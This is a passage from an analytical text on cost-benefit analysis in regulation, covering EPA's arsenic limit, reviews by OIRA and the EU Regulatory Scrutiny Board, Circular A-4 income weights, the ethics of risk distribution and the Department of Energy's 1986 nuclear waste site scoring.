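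National totals also hide large differences in household cost between towns. Where treatment was needed, EPA expected it to cost the average household $327 a year in systems serving fewer than 100 people and 86 cents in those serving more than a million. Resources' *The Arsenic Rule* argues that such a small reduction in risk may be worth a dollar a year to a household but hardly $300. This objection is sound for a small town with arsenic just over the limit but weaker for one with several times as much, because residents' risk depends on the concentration, not the town's size. EPA could not act on the objection anyway, because the law required one limit for the whole country.

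### The shape of the curve

The most consequential assumption is how risk changes between the high doses in the studies and the low doses in American tap water. EPA assumed that risk is proportional to dose, so a tenth of the dose carries a tenth of the risk. Jason Burnett and Robert Hahn, economists at a joint center of two Washington think tanks, thought the risk at low doses was smaller than that. *The arsenic controversy* (2001), a set of articles in the Cato Institute's magazine Regulation, includes their recalculation. Research had found that the body can metabolize 80 percent of the arsenic it takes in at low levels, and they assumed that this cuts the risk by the same 80 percent. They called the assumption reasonable but admitted that nobody knew how much safer metabolized arsenic is.

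The physicist Richard Wilson took the other side in the same issue of Regulation. He pointed out that one of the substances the body turns arsenic into causes bladder cancer in rodents, which directly undercuts the assumption. He also gave the standard argument for a straight-line relationship between dose and risk. If a chemical speeds up a step in a process that already produces cancers, a little more of it produces a few more cancers, and no dose is too small to have an effect. In Chile, water with 500 parts per billion of arsenic had raised people's lifetime risk of death by about 10 percentage points. A straight line from there to zero gives an added risk of about 1 percentage point at the old American limit of 50 parts per billion.

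Wilson's line implies far more deaths than EPA's. Burnett and Hahn put the affected population at about 10 million. If treatment lowered the arsenic in those people's water by an average of 5 parts per billion, a figure used here only for illustration, his line would mean about 130 fewer deaths a year, compared with EPA's estimate of 21 to 30. So analysts who agree on a straight line can still produce estimates that differ severalfold, depending on which population's data they base it on.

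More data from high doses would not show how large the risk is at low doses. Sunstein (2001), in *The Arithmetic of Arsenic*, quotes a toxicology textbook on models that fit the same observations but differ 70,000-fold in the risk they predict at low doses. The National Research Council, which advises the government on science, had reported in 1999 that no human study was large enough to show whether arsenic at 50 parts per billion causes cancer. In September 2001, in *Arsenic in Drinking Water: 2001 Update*, the council found that what was known about how arsenic causes cancer did not determine the shape of the curve relating dose to risk, and it too used a straight line. It estimated that drinking water with 10 parts per billion of arsenic over a lifetime gives a person more than a 3 in 1,000 chance of bladder or lung cancer.

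EPA had estimated the risk remaining under its new limit at 1 in 10,000 or less. The two estimates are not quite comparable, because EPA averaged over people whose treated water would often contain less than 10 parts per billion. Even so, the council's estimate was much higher, which strengthened the case for the limit that Burnett and Hahn had argued against.

### The delay before cancer appears

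EPA's main estimate counted every prevented death as if it would otherwise have happened immediately. The agency conceded that this was unlikely, since cancers can take decades to develop. In July 2000 a committee of EPA's Science Advisory Board, a body of outside experts, had recommended discounting for the delay in the main analysis. EPA made the adjustment only in a sensitivity analysis, because it had no sound evidence of how long the delay was. That is a poor reason, because leaving out the delay amounts to assuming it is zero, which EPA itself thought unlikely.

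The effect is large. Suppose the rule costs C a year, the VSL is V, the discount rate is r and deaths begin to fall L years after the water improves. Ignoring nonfatal cancers, the rule breaks even when the number of deaths it prevents each year is

N = C(1 + r)^L / V

With EPA's costs and its VSL of $6.1 million, this gives the following numbers.

| Delay | Deaths to prevent each year at 3 percent | At 7 percent |
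|---|---|---|
| none | 30 | 34 |
| 10 years | 40 | 66 |
| 20 years | 53 | 130 |

EPA's estimate of 21 to 30 deaths barely reaches the first number in the table and falls short of the others. An estimate based on linear extrapolation from the Chilean data might reach them all.

Burnett and Hahn discounted the value of each life over 20 years at 7 percent and allowed for rising incomes, which lowered it from $6.1 million to $1.8 million. Wilson objected that the public plainly does not discount lives like this, because it would then spend very little on burying toxic waste. His evidence is weaker than he suggests, since people may support cleaning up waste dumps for reasons unrelated to discounting, such as anger at the company that left the waste.

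A second panel from the Science Advisory Board raised a better objection. Its review of EPA's benefit estimates, *Arsenic Rule Benefits Analysis* (Cropper, Bull and colleagues, 2001), distinguished the cessation lag, which is the time from a drop in exposure to a drop in deaths, from the time between first exposure and cancer. Only the cessation lag matters for the benefits of cleaner water. If arsenic mainly hastens cancers that something else has started, as EPA suspected, deaths could begin to fall within a few years even though the typical cancer takes decades to develop. A lag of twenty years may then be much too long. The panel recommended that EPA try several lags and quantify some of the unpriced illnesses, including heart disease.

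### The value of a life

The $6.1 million figure came mostly from wage studies. EPA reported that adjusting it for income growth since 1990 would raise it to as much as $6.8 million. EPA also reported that one researcher thought people might pay twice as much to avoid death from cancer as to avoid a sudden death at work. According to EPA, the Science Advisory Board's benefits panel endorsed $6.1 million as a central estimate but said a premium for cancer was likely.

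*The $6.1 Million Question*, by the economist Frank Ackerman and the law professor Lisa Heinzerling (2002), criticized the wage data behind the number as out of date and argued that there are good reasons to reject putting a price on life altogether. Better wage data would answer the first criticism, but sensitivity analysis can't address the second, because it only tries different values of V. Someone who rejects pricing life still has to choose between a limit of 3 and a limit of 10, though, and the choice implies that some number of deaths is not worth another $500 million a year to prevent.

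Heinzerling's *Regulatory Costs of Mythic Proportions* (1998) showed that some of the very high costs per life saved in well-known tables of regulations came from discounting lives saved in the future. Burnett and Hahn's best estimate was that the arsenic rule would cost $65 million per life saved, but they counted a life saved in twenty years as about three-tenths of a life. Without that discount, their annual estimates of $210 million in costs and 11 lives saved give about $19 million per life.

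The difference matters for Burnett and Hahn's most striking claim, that the rule would probably kill more people than it saved. Higher water bills leave families less to spend on doctors and safer cars, and economists estimated that every $10 million to $50 million in costs leads to one extra death. Burnett and Hahn used $15 million. At $65 million per life saved, the rule looks clearly harmful, but $19 million is only slightly above their figure and well within the range of economists' estimates.

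### The ranges side by side

Burnett and Hahn published the multipliers they used to get from EPA's figures to their own. They began with 28 deaths prevented, near the top of EPA's range. For their best estimate, they doubled this to allow for cancers to which EPA had not assigned a dollar value, then divided by five to allow for a dose-response curve that falls below a straight line, which gives 11. For the high estimate, they kept the straight line and multiplied by four, which gives 112. They used EPA's costs throughout because they had no others.

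| Analysis | Deaths prevented per year | Benefits per year ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| EPA, main estimate | 21–30 | 140–198 |
| EPA, 20-year delay, 3 percent, fatal cancers only | 21–30 | 73–112 |
| EPA, 20-year delay, 7 percent, fatal cancers only | 21–30 | 34–52 |
| Burnett and Hahn, low | 5.5 | 10 |
| Burnett and Hahn, best | 11 | 20 |
| Burnett and Hahn, high | 110 | 200 |
| Sunstein | 0–112 | 0–560 |

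Sunstein, then a law professor at Chicago, argued that his whole range was reasonable and that no decision was obviously right. The body of his August 2001 draft gives yet another range, from $10 million to $1.2 billion. He expected that a competent lawyer could attack almost any limit EPA chose as too strict or too lenient, and concluded that courts should defer to the agency if it had been open and reasonable. He still thought the analysis indispensable, because it shows where and why people disagree. The Center for Progressive Reform, which favors stronger regulation, was more critical. Its *Fiddling while Rome burns* calls his article practically a manual for getting whatever answer one wants.

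Critics of EPA's analysis changed its result substantially, but only by making assumptions that others could see and challenge. For example, Burnett and Hahn ran a simulation that varied the uncertain inputs together and found that costs exceeded benefits in 94 percent of the runs, by $116 million on average. They let the shape of the dose-response curve lower EPA's risk estimate by up to 90 percent but never raise it. On average, their inputs multiply EPA's estimate of deaths prevented by 0.43 for the curve and by 2.33 for unpriced benefits. These adjustments nearly cancel out, so the simulated rule prevents about 28 deaths a year, as in EPA's analysis. By Burnett and Hahn's own figures, preventing 28 deaths a year with no delay between lower exposure and fewer deaths would leave costs $40 million above benefits, so about two-thirds of the average loss comes from the delay and the discount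 rate. A reader who accepts the National Research Council's higher risk estimate, or a shorter delay, has no reason to accept the 94 percent figure.

Sunstein's range is also less discouraging than it looks, because the assumptions behind it are not all equally likely and the council's second report made its low end less plausible. The remaining dispute was mostly over what number to multiply EPA's risk estimate by and how long the benefits would take to appear.

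### What the checking changed

Public comment had the clearest effect on the rule. In June 2000, EPA proposed a limit of 5 parts per billion. After reading the objections, it corrected for the arsenic in Taiwanese food and cooking water, revised its costs and set the limit at 10. At the proposed limit, even the highest estimate of the benefits was lower than the costs.

In 2001, the National Academy of Sciences then reviewed the science, EPA's drinking water council the costs, and the Science Advisory Board the benefits. EPA announced on October 31 that it would not postpone the rule again, and the limit stayed at 10 parts per billion. Water systems still had until January 2006 to comply, so the dispute did not delay cleaner water. It is hard to say how much the reviews influenced the outcome. The council's findings gave the administration a scientific reason to keep the limit, but it was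 also under pressure from newspapers and the House of Representatives, which had voted to reinstate the limit. Agencies also don't have to follow a sound analysis. The Energy Department had its ranking of nuclear waste sites reviewed in 1986 and then departed from the ranking when it chose sites.

No review could check the final result, because more than 150,000 Americans were dying of lung cancer each year and a drop of 20 or 30 deaths can't be detected in a number that size. The costs are easier to observe in principle. But Morgan and Simon note in their retrospective cost study, *National primary drinking water regulation for arsenic*, that EPA expected about 4,100 systems to need treatment, 97 percent of them serving 10,000 people or fewer. To measure the costs, someone would have to collect bills from thousands of small utilities and work out how much of each was due to arsenic.

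### Scorecards and hindsight

The arsenic analysis was much better than most. In *How Well Does the U.S. Government Do Benefit-Cost Analysis?* (2007), Hahn and Patrick Dudley scored 74 EPA analyses from the Reagan, George H. W. Bush and Clinton administrations against a checklist of things a reader should be able to find, such as a comparison of alternatives or an estimate of net benefits. Over 70 percent gave no figure for net benefits. Quality varied widely among the analyses and did not clearly improve over time.

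A checklist's advantage is that two scorers will mostly agree, whatever they think of the regulation. But a high score doesn't show that the numbers are right. EPA's arsenic analysis and Burnett and Hahn's reply would both score well, even though their central estimates of the benefits differ by a factor of eight.

*On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (2000), by Winston Harrington, Richard Morgenstern and Peter Nelson, compares the original cost estimates for 28 regulations with later figures. The estimate of total cost was too high for 14 regulations and too low for 3. Critics of industry often cite this finding as proof that regulation costs less than expected. Wilson gives the example of vinyl chloride, a carcinogen used to make plastic. Manufacturers expected that protecting their workers would be expensive, but after they sealed their equipment, they saved money because material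 no longer leaked away.

For the 28 regulations, estimates of the cost per unit of pollution removed were too low about as often as too high, except under rules that gave firms a financial incentive and let them choose the method. Total costs were lower than predicted largely because the rules removed less pollution than expected. Some firms had not complied, and others had less to clean up than the agency thought. In those cases the benefits were probably overestimated too, so the error in net benefits could go either way. The sample is also small and includes only regulations that someone later studied.

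In 2005, the White House budget office reached a similar result for a wider set of rules. Among 47 regulations, the predicted ratio of benefits to costs was roughly right for 11, too high for 22 and too low for 14. Errors like these are tolerable when one option is much better than the others, as with the Dutch river dikes, but they are too large to support a choice between arsenic limits as close as 10 and 20.

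### Official reviewers

The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), which Congress created within the White House budget office in 1980, does most of the checking inside the US government. Under a 1993 executive order, agencies send OIRA drafts of their significant rules with an analysis of costs and benefits, and OIRA can send a draft back. Circular A-4 now sets the method for these analyses. EPA wrote its arsenic analysis partly to satisfy the order, and the 7 percent discount rate in it was the one the budget office preferred.

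OIRA reviews a rule before it is final, when criticism can still change it, and its staff have read enough analyses to recognize a weak one. But OIRA works for the president, as do the heads of most agencies. That position helps it stop an agency from exaggerating the benefits of a rule the White House dislikes, but makes it hard to object when the White House wants an estimate left out.

In January 2026 EPA stopped putting a money value on the health benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone, two of the most harmful common air pollutants. It announced the change in the economic analysis for new limits on gas-burning turbines. It argued that its earlier estimates had given the public a false sense of precision. It said it would keep estimating how many tons of pollution a rule prevents, and would return to money values once it had enough confidence in the models. Two years earlier, it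 had valued the health benefits of a stricter standard for fine particles at up to $46 billion in 2032.

The complaint about false precision has some merit, as the arsenic figures show. The usual remedy is to publish a range, as EPA did for arsenic with much thinner evidence than exists for fine particles. Epidemiologists have studied fine particles in very large populations at the concentrations Americans actually breathe, while the arsenic estimates were extrapolated from villages with far dirtier water. Leaving out the dollar value of reducing pollution means comparing costs in dollars with tons of pollution. Outsiders can't test an assumption that has no number, and officials who want a figure for net benefits are likely to treat the missing value as zero.

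The European Commission's reviewer is the Regulatory Scrutiny Board, a panel of Commission officials and experts recruited from outside. It reviews the impact assessment for a proposed law. If the board rejects the assessment, the responsible department normally has to revise and resubmit it. The Commission publishes the board's opinions, which makes them more useful to outsiders than OIRA's mostly private exchanges with agencies.

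The board rejected the first assessment for the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, after a meeting on December 16, 2020. It found the policy options incomplete and wanted a clearer account of how the law would fit with other legislation and how much companies would have to pay. It approved a revised version in March 2021 with reservations, still wanting the Commission to explain where its cost estimates came from and why they differed from those in the study the Commission had ordered. The Commission proposed the law in April 2021.

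The revised assessment compared five options, from voluntary labels to binding requirements for all AI systems. The Commission chose binding requirements for high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants, and voluntary codes for the rest. It estimated that compliance would add €6,000 to €7,000 to the cost of an average high-risk system worth €170,000, and that verifying compliance could add another €3,000 to €7,500. It didn't put a money value on the benefits, chiefly fewer injuries and fewer violations of people's rights. The assessment therefore can't show that the chosen option has the largest net benefit, and critics can recalculate only the costs.

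In July 2021 the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that generally opposes such regulation, used the commissioned study to predict that the AI Act would cost Europe €31 billion over five years. Researchers at the Centre for European Policy Studies, which had helped write the study, replied that the think tank had applied the requirements to far too many AI systems and had assumed that companies were not already doing any of what the act required. As with arsenic, publishing the inputs did not prevent a misleading recalculation, but it let others find the errors within weeks.

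A more serious limit of the board's review was that the Commission's proposal contained no specific duties for developers of general-purpose AI models, the kind behind chatbots. The EU's governments and the European Parliament added those duties after ChatGPT had made such models famous, and they became law in 2024. Neither the impact assessment nor the board's two opinions had considered what the duties would cost or which harms they would prevent.

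## Who gains and who loses under US Circular A-4

When EPA added up the cost of its arsenic limit, it counted a dollar from a farm worker the same as a dollar from a surgeon. Circular A-4, the White House's instructions to US agencies on cost-benefit analysis, has called for this equal weighting for most of its history. From November 2023 to February 2025, it also let agencies give a poor person's dollar more weight than a rich person's.

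The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued the first Circular A-4 in September 2003. In it, OMB urged agencies to describe who would gain and who would lose from a rule, but separately from the main estimate. Equitable Growth (2023), a Washington think tank that favored distributional weights, complained that agencies rarely did so and objected to the treatment of transfers, meaning money that a rule moves from one group to another. When the first Trump administration proposed tighter eligibility for food stamps in 2019, the billions of dollars that recipients would lose appeared in the analysis only as a transfer to the federal government. This is correct under the Kaldor-Hicks test, because the government's gain cancels out the recipients' loss.

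OMB proposed a new version of Circular A-4 in April 2023. OMB (2023) reports that it received 4,498 public comments and that a contractor chose nine outside experts to review the draft. The final text of November 2023 lowered the discount rate for most purposes to 2 percent and let agencies weight costs and benefits by income. According to GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A4* (2023), the revision applied to proposed rules from March 1, 2024, but to most final rules only from January 1, 2025. The new Trump administration withdrew it on February 12, 2025, and brought back the 2003 text, so the revision was in force for most final rules for only six weeks. In April, OMB's *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94* (2025) restored the 1992 text of Circular A-94, which covers federal spending programs and had adopted the same weights.

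OMB's published list of memoranda shows no further change to Circular A-4 up to late June 2026. But an October 2025 OMB memo changed how agencies may justify repealing a rule. The Regulatory Review's *Another Blow to Regulatory Benefit-Cost Analysis* (2025), by the former OIRA analyst Stuart Shapiro, reports that agencies no longer have to quantify certain benefits of deregulation, such as "increases in the scope of private freedom." The memo also cut OIRA's time for reviewing a repeal from 90 days to 28. Shapiro reads the memo as an instruction to ignore an analysis that shows a repeal to be costly. That may be too strong, since JD Supra's *Speeding Up Deregulation* describes the memo as encouraging cost-benefit analysis wherever possible. Agencies could still publish how large an unpriced benefit would have to be to justify a repeal, as EPA could have done for arsenic.

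### How the weights work

The 2023 text gave a formula for the weight on each dollar that a group gains or loses:

w = (median income / group's income)^e

The exponent e describes how fast an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. If e is 0, a dollar is worth the same to everyone, so every weight is 1. If e is 1, a dollar is worth half as much to someone with twice the income, so losing 1 percent of income is equally bad for everybody. Viscusi (2024), in *Why Office of Management and Budget's (OMB) Social Welfare Function Is Not Society's Social Welfare Function*, confirms that OMB set e at 1.4. A dollar then counts as about $25 for people on a tenth of the median income, $2.64 for people on half the median, and 38 cents for people on twice the median.

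Suppose a rule costs each person with half the median income $100 and gives $300 to each of an equal number of people with twice the median. Without weights, the net benefit is $200 for each pair of one poorer and one richer person. With OMB's weights, the loss counts as $264 and the gain as $114, for a net loss of $150 per pair.

| e | Weighted loss of the poorer person ($) | Weighted gain of the richer person ($) | Net result per pair ($) |
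|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no weights) | 100 | 300 | +200 |
| 1 | 200 | 150 | −50 |
| 1.3 | 246 | 122 | −124 |
| 1.4 | 264 | 114 | −150 |

The result changes sign when e is about 0.8, so anyone who thinks a given percentage of income matters about equally to rich and poor people should reject the rule, at least if no one compensates the losers.

The 1.3 in the table is the value of e in the 2022 edition of the UK Treasury's Green Book, the equivalent guide for British officials. The Green Book used the same kind of formula and advised officials to show weighted results next to unweighted ones. The small difference in e hardly matters here. Weighting was optional in both countries, so analysts could use weights only when they helped the preferred option.

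The argument for weights is that an additional dollar is worth more to a poor person than to a wealthy one, as McKenney writes in *Updating Circular A-4*. Adding up unweighted dollars isn't neutral, because it amounts to setting e at 0, and few economists would defend that value as a description of how much money matters to people. It also affects estimates of harms such as pollution. Poor people can't pay as much as rich people to avoid pollution, so measuring harm by willingness to pay will tend to make pollution seem less harmful where they live.

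Choosing a value for e is harder than accepting that it is above zero. Economists can estimate it from how much people pay for insurance, for example, which shows how much a person minds being poorer in one situation than in another. But the weights compare different people, and insurance purchases don't show whether a dollar means more to one person than to another. OMB assumes that everyone gets the same satisfaction from the same income. This is a moral assumption rather than an empirical finding, though a reasonable one for a government to make about its citizens.

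Viscusi objects that the weights moved policy analysis from efficiency to redistribution, and that applying them to property losses could be very wasteful. Suppose an agency can prevent either $1 million of flood damage to people on half the median income or $6 million of damage to people on twice the median, at the same cost. After weighting, the first benefit counts as $2.6 million and the second as $2.3 million, so the agency protects the poorer group. Both groups would prefer that it protect the richer group and transfer, say, $2 million of the savings to the poorer one.

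### Taxes instead of weights

The best-known case against weights centers on the hypothetical handover of $2 million. The legal economists Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell argued in 1994 that governments should leave redistribution to taxes and benefits. Redistributing through any policy reduces the reward for earning more, just as an income tax does. A regulation chosen for its effect on incomes also reduces that reward, and it is a worse regulation than one chosen without regard to incomes.

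In the earlier example, the government could adopt the rule, tax each richer person $100 more and give the money to a poorer person. The poorer person would then lose nothing and the richer one would still gain $200. Even if half the tax were lost to administration and reduced work, the government could raise $200 to deliver $100, and the richer person would still gain $100. Rejecting the rule because of its weighted loss gives up these gains. Under OMB's weights, it is also worth taking almost $7 from someone on twice the median income to give $1 to someone on half of it. A tax system would do worse than that only if it lost more than about $6 of every $7 it raised.

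This argument is convincing if the tax change happens. But an agency that writes water or car safety rules can't raise taxes, and Congress rarely adjusts them to compensate the losers from a particular regulation. Without a tax change, the poorer people in the example lose $100 each. Kaplow and Shavell's reasoning is stronger for lasting patterns that Congress will eventually take into account, such as wage inequality, than for a burden on a few thousand households in small towns.

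It also assumes that the government doesn't obstruct redistribution through taxes. In *Reforming regulation*, a proposal from October 2026, Leiserson argues that cost-benefit analysis now obstructs it. In 2024 the Treasury announced measures against a form of tax avoidance by large partnerships and expected them to raise more than $100 billion over ten years. When the Trump administration moved to reverse part of these measures, its analysis reported that this would save $163 million in paperwork and have no other material economic effect. The lost tax revenue counted as a transfer. Almost any rule that collects more tax will fail this kind of analysis, which counts the cost of collection and ignores the money collected. Leiserson would exempt tax and benefit rules from formal cost-benefit analysis. That seems right for anyone who accepts Kaplow and Shavell's argument, which depends on judging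 taxes by how well they redistribute.

Agencies could also publish a table of gains and losses by income group without weighting them, which avoids choosing a value for e. Officials could then see when a rule leaves poor people worse off and decide how much that matters. This was the purpose of the separate description in the 2003 text. But an unweighted total is much easier to quote than a table, and under the 2003 text the total remains the main result. Graham and Noe (2026) discuss what kind of distributional analysis should accompany cost-benefit analysis now that the weights are gone.

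### Weighted costs and unweighted lives

US agencies use the same VSL for rich and poor people. Most people think this is fair, but it fits badly with income weights. The law professor Daniel Hemel examined the combination in *Regulation and Redistribution with Lives in the Balance* (2022), using the federal rule that requires rear-view cameras in new cars. Car buyers pay for the cameras, which mainly protect small children.

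The trouble arises when the people a rule protects also pay for it. Suppose the VSL is $10 million for people on the median income, and the amount people would pay for safety is proportional to their income. A group of 100,000 people on half the median would then pay up to $50 each to cut their risk of death by one in 100,000, or $5 million to prevent one expected death. A group of the same size on twice the median would pay up to $200 each, or $20 million.

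| | Half the median income | Twice the median income |
|---|---|---|
| What the group would pay to prevent one death ($ million) | 5 | 20 |
| Highest cost that passes without weights ($ million) | 10 | 10 |
| Highest cost that passes with weighted costs and a single VSL ($ million) | 3.8 | 26.4 |

A rule that costs each poorer person $45 gives them safety they value at more than that. But an agency would reject it, because its weighted cost is nearly $12 million and the death it prevents still counts as $10 million. The same agency would approve a rule that charges each richer person $250 for safety they value at $200. By using weights meant to help poor people, the agency would therefore deny them safety they are willing to pay for. EPA expected arsenic treatment to cost households in the smallest water systems $327 a year. In a poor town, that cost would count as about $860, while the value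 of the cancers prevented would stay the same.

Leaving out the weights doesn't solve the problem either. With a single VSL and no weights, an agency can make people in the poorer group spend up to $100 each on safety they value at $50. A single VSL clearly favors poor people only when someone else pays for their protection, and it is often hard to tell who pays. A factory owner who has to install a filter may recover the cost from customers or workers.

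One defense of the single VSL is that it already includes the weights. If a poorer person's own VSL is lower by exactly as much as the weight is higher, the two cancel out and every life has the same weighted value. With e at 1.4, this requires people on half the median income to have a VSL of $3.8 million. Viscusi criticizes OMB for assuming such a complete offset instead of using evidence on how the VSL varies with income. If the VSL is proportional to income, as in the example, applying the weights to each group's own VSL gives $13.2 million for preventing a death in the poorer group and $7.6 million in the richer one. Without weights, the figures would be $5 million and $20 million. Officials would find the weighted figures hard to defend in public and the unweighted ones even harder.

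### Risk without consent

Income weights also don't account for whether people agreed to a risk. A well-paid engineer who lives next to a new chemical storage site has as much reason to object to it as a poorer neighbor. The site can pass the Kaldor-Hicks test even if nobody asks for her consent or compensates her.

The size of the compensation depends on whether the analyst asks what people would pay to prevent a risk or what they would want in return for accepting it. Suppose the store gives each of 100 neighbors an added one in 10,000 chance of death. Each would pay $1,000 to prevent this, but would want $3,000 to agree to it. The neighbors' total loss is then $100,000 by the first measure and $300,000 by the second. If the store is worth $200,000 to its owner and customers, it passes by the first measure and fails by the second. *The Social Mismanagement of Risk?* (Linnerooth-Buyer, 1993)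 cites the economist Ezra Mishan's advice that economists should make no recommendation when the two measures disagree. The gap tends to widen as the risk grows. A person facing certain death can pay no more than she owns to avoid it, while most people would not accept it for any sum. This is another reason not to apply the VSL to large risks imposed on a few people.

The right measure depends on whether the neighbors have a right to be free of the risk. If they do, the store's owner has to buy their agreement, but if the owner has a right to build, the neighbors have to pay him to stop. A cost-benefit analyst can calculate the result in either case but can't determine from the calculation who has the right.

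In *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003), the Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson rejects the idea that a risk to one person is acceptable whenever the total benefits to everyone outweigh the total risks. He holds that people have a right not to be exposed to risk by others, though other considerations can override it. If the right were absolute, nobody could drive a car or heat a house without the agreement of everyone nearby. Hansson therefore allows an exposure if it is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. For example, drivers endanger one another, but each gets to use the roads in return.

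The neighbors of the chemical store could accept it on these terms if they benefit from such stores and other districts take their share of them, but not if the city puts every dangerous site in their district. It is hard to decide how much to include in the system. A defender of Kaldor-Hicks can reply that nearly everyone gains more than they lose over hundreds of projects, which sounds much like a system that works to everyone's advantage. But the defender usually assumes that the gains and losses even out, and Hansson's criterion requires each person exposed to gain more than they lose. Someone who lives beside the store can ask for evidence that she does.

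Shrader-Frechette (2005), in *A Defense of Risk-Cost-Benefit Analysis*, agrees with many criticisms of the method but thinks they justify reforming it. She argues that critics who reject it without naming a better method haven't shown that governments should stop using it. Analysts could count an unequally distributed risk as more costly than an equally distributed one, or give priority to the people who are worst off. She also suggests that groups with different ethical assumptions do competing analyses of the same project, which she reports has worked in Ann Arbor and Cambridge, Massachusetts.

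Competing analyses would show whether the store passes only because its owner assumed a right to build. Giving imposed risks more weight is less satisfactory. If the analyst triples the neighbors' loss from $100,000 to $300,000, the store fails, but it passes again if it is worth $400,000 to its customers. A multiplier raises the benefit needed to justify imposing a risk, but it never rules the risk out. Anyone who believes, with Hansson, that the exposed person must benefit needs a separate condition that no gain to others can outweigh. The individual minimum in Dutch flood law is such a condition, although it limits the size of the risk and doesn't depend on consent.

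Actually paying the neighbors would address the objection more directly. At $3,000 each, their consent would cost $300,000, and if the owner couldn't afford that, the store would not be worth building by the neighbors' standard. Payment works best for small risks that people understand and can refuse. It also tends to move dangerous sites to places where people need the money, because they will accept less. The size of the payment can't settle whether their agreement is free enough to justify the risk.

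### Equal risks and large accidents

Many people want a government to spread unavoidable risks evenly and to take special care to prevent accidents that kill many people at once. Ralph Keeney proved in *Equity and Public Risk* (1980) that a decision-maker who maximizes expected utility can't consistently want both if utility depends only on the number of deaths.

An example with two people, Ann and Ben, shows why. A town has to choose among three arrangements, each with 0.02 expected deaths. It can put the whole risk on Ann, expose both to separate dangers, or expose both to one danger that would kill them together.

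| Arrangement | Ann's risk | Ben's risk | Chance of exactly one death | Chance of two deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann alone | 2% | 0 | 2% | 0 |
| Separate dangers | 1% | 1% | 1.98% | 0.01% |
| Shared danger | 1% | 1% | 0 | 1% |

Let D₁ be how bad one death is and D₂ how bad two deaths are. The expected harm is 0.02D₁ if Ann bears all the risk and 0.0198D₁ + 0.0001D₂ if the dangers are separate. Someone who prefers separate dangers because they are fairer must think the second figure is smaller, which is true only if

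D₂ < 2D₁

The expected harm from the shared danger is 0.01D₂. Someone who prefers separate dangers to this one, because they are less likely to kill both people, must think that

D₂ > 2D₁

Spreading the risk fairly between Ann and Ben creates a small chance that both die, which was impossible when only Ann was in danger. A town that especially wants to avoid double deaths must count that chance against the fairer arrangement.

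The same thing happens in larger groups. Linnerooth-Buyer compares an independent 1 in 1,000 risk of death for each of 1,000 people with a 50 percent risk for two of them. On average, one person dies in either case. But the concentrated risk can kill at most two people, while the fairer, evenly spread risk could in principle kill all 1,000. Few people would consider that a reason to choose the concentrated risk.

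She answers Keeney by distinguishing two kinds of aversion to disasters. People may dislike a large number of deaths in itself, or they may dislike having one event decide everyone's fate when none of them can influence it. Only the first kind requires D₂ to be more than twice D₁. People can prefer separate dangers to a shared one because they want some control over their own risk, and prefer them to Ann bearing all the danger because that is unfair. Neither preference requires them to think that the second death is worse than the first.

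Linnerooth-Buyer thinks this violates expected utility theory and concludes that the theory may be the wrong standard. A less drastic response is to drop Keeney's assumption that only the number of deaths counts. An analyst can count unfairness and loss of control as consequences, give them their own values, and still maximize expected utility. The decision-maker then has to state how many extra expected deaths she would accept for a fairer or less collective risk, which most officials would rather not do.

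Cost-benefit analysis in its usual form ignores all of this. At a VSL of $10 million, the arrangements for Ann and Ben all have an expected loss of $200,000. Linnerooth-Buyer explains that economists arrive at neutrality about large accidents by assuming that people care only about their own chance of survival and that nobody else would pay to protect them. If people would pay more to avoid dying in a nuclear accident than on the road, willingness to pay gives no reason to ignore that preference. Some of her sources think the government should ignore it anyway, because its duty is to save as many lives as it can. That is a respectable moral position, but it overrides the preferences that cost-benefit analysis usually relies on.

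A better reason for treating one accident with 1,000 deaths as worse than 1,000 separate deaths is that it can overwhelm hospitals, destroy a town's economy and leave nobody to look after the survivors. An analyst can count these effects directly instead of giving each additional death more weight than the last. Keeney's conflict also depends on keeping the expected number of deaths fixed. If the town can afford to reduce both separate dangers to 0.5 percent, Ann and Ben face equal risks, the expected number of deaths falls by half and the chance that both die falls to one in 40,000.

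## Contested values in choosing a US nuclear waste site

In 1986 four managers at the U.S. Department of Energy put values on deaths, disrupted towns and damaged sacred places to help choose a site for a national repository, a deep mine that would hold highly radioactive waste permanently. The Nuclear Waste Policy Act of 1982 required the Department to nominate at least five sites and recommend three of them to the president for detailed study. Merkhofer and Keeney (1987) wrote in *A Multiattribute Utility Analysis of Alternative Sites* that the detailed studies, which involved sinking shafts for underground tests, would cost up to $1 billion per site.

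The five candidates were Yucca Mountain in Nevada (hardened volcanic ash), Hanford in Washington State (basalt), and three salt formations: Richton Dome in Mississippi, Deaf Smith County in Texas and Davis Canyon in Utah. In December 1984 the Department used three simple scoring methods to compare them and proposed studying Yucca Mountain, Deaf Smith and Hanford. The National Academy of Sciences' Board on Radioactive Waste Management, a panel of outside experts, called the comparison "unsatisfactory, inadequate, undocumented, and biased." The Department then redid it using multi-attribute utility analysis, a form of decision analysis for options whose consequences are measured in different units.

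### From fourteen harms to one score

Analysts begin by listing what the decision-maker wants to achieve. The Department of Energy (1986) wanted to minimize deaths, environmental damage, disruption of nearby towns and costs during the roughly 80 years before sealing the repository. After that, it wanted to minimize the escape of radioactive material, both in the first 10,000 years and in the 90,000 years that followed.

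Each objective needs a measure, and the Department used fourteen for the period before closure. Deaths and costs have natural units, but the analysts had to write scales for the other harms. On the scale for local disruption, level 0 meant 2,000 newcomers spread over a region of 100,000 people. Level 4, the worst, meant 10,000 newcomers in an area with 10,000 residents, displaced homes or farms, and a major diversion of water.

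Panels of technical specialists, each led by someone from the Department, scored every site on every measure. Decision analysts separately interviewed four senior managers from the Department's waste office about trade-offs, such as how much extra they would spend on a repository to prevent one death. The managers didn't know the scores and the specialists didn't know the trade-offs, which made it harder for anyone to tilt the result toward a favorite site. The managers' answers imply these values:

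| Harm | Value ($ million) |
|---|---|
| Death of one worker | 1 |
| Death of one member of the public | 4 |
| Worst level of local disruption | 500 |
| Worst level of noise and spoiled views | 100 |
| Worst level of damage to wildlife and habitats | 30 |
| Worst level of damage to historical and religious places | 20 |

To combine the scores, the analysts multiplied the amount of each harm, C, by its value per unit, K, and added the results:

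total harm = K₁C₁ + K₂C₂ + … + K₁₄C₁₄

utility = 121 − total harm / 200

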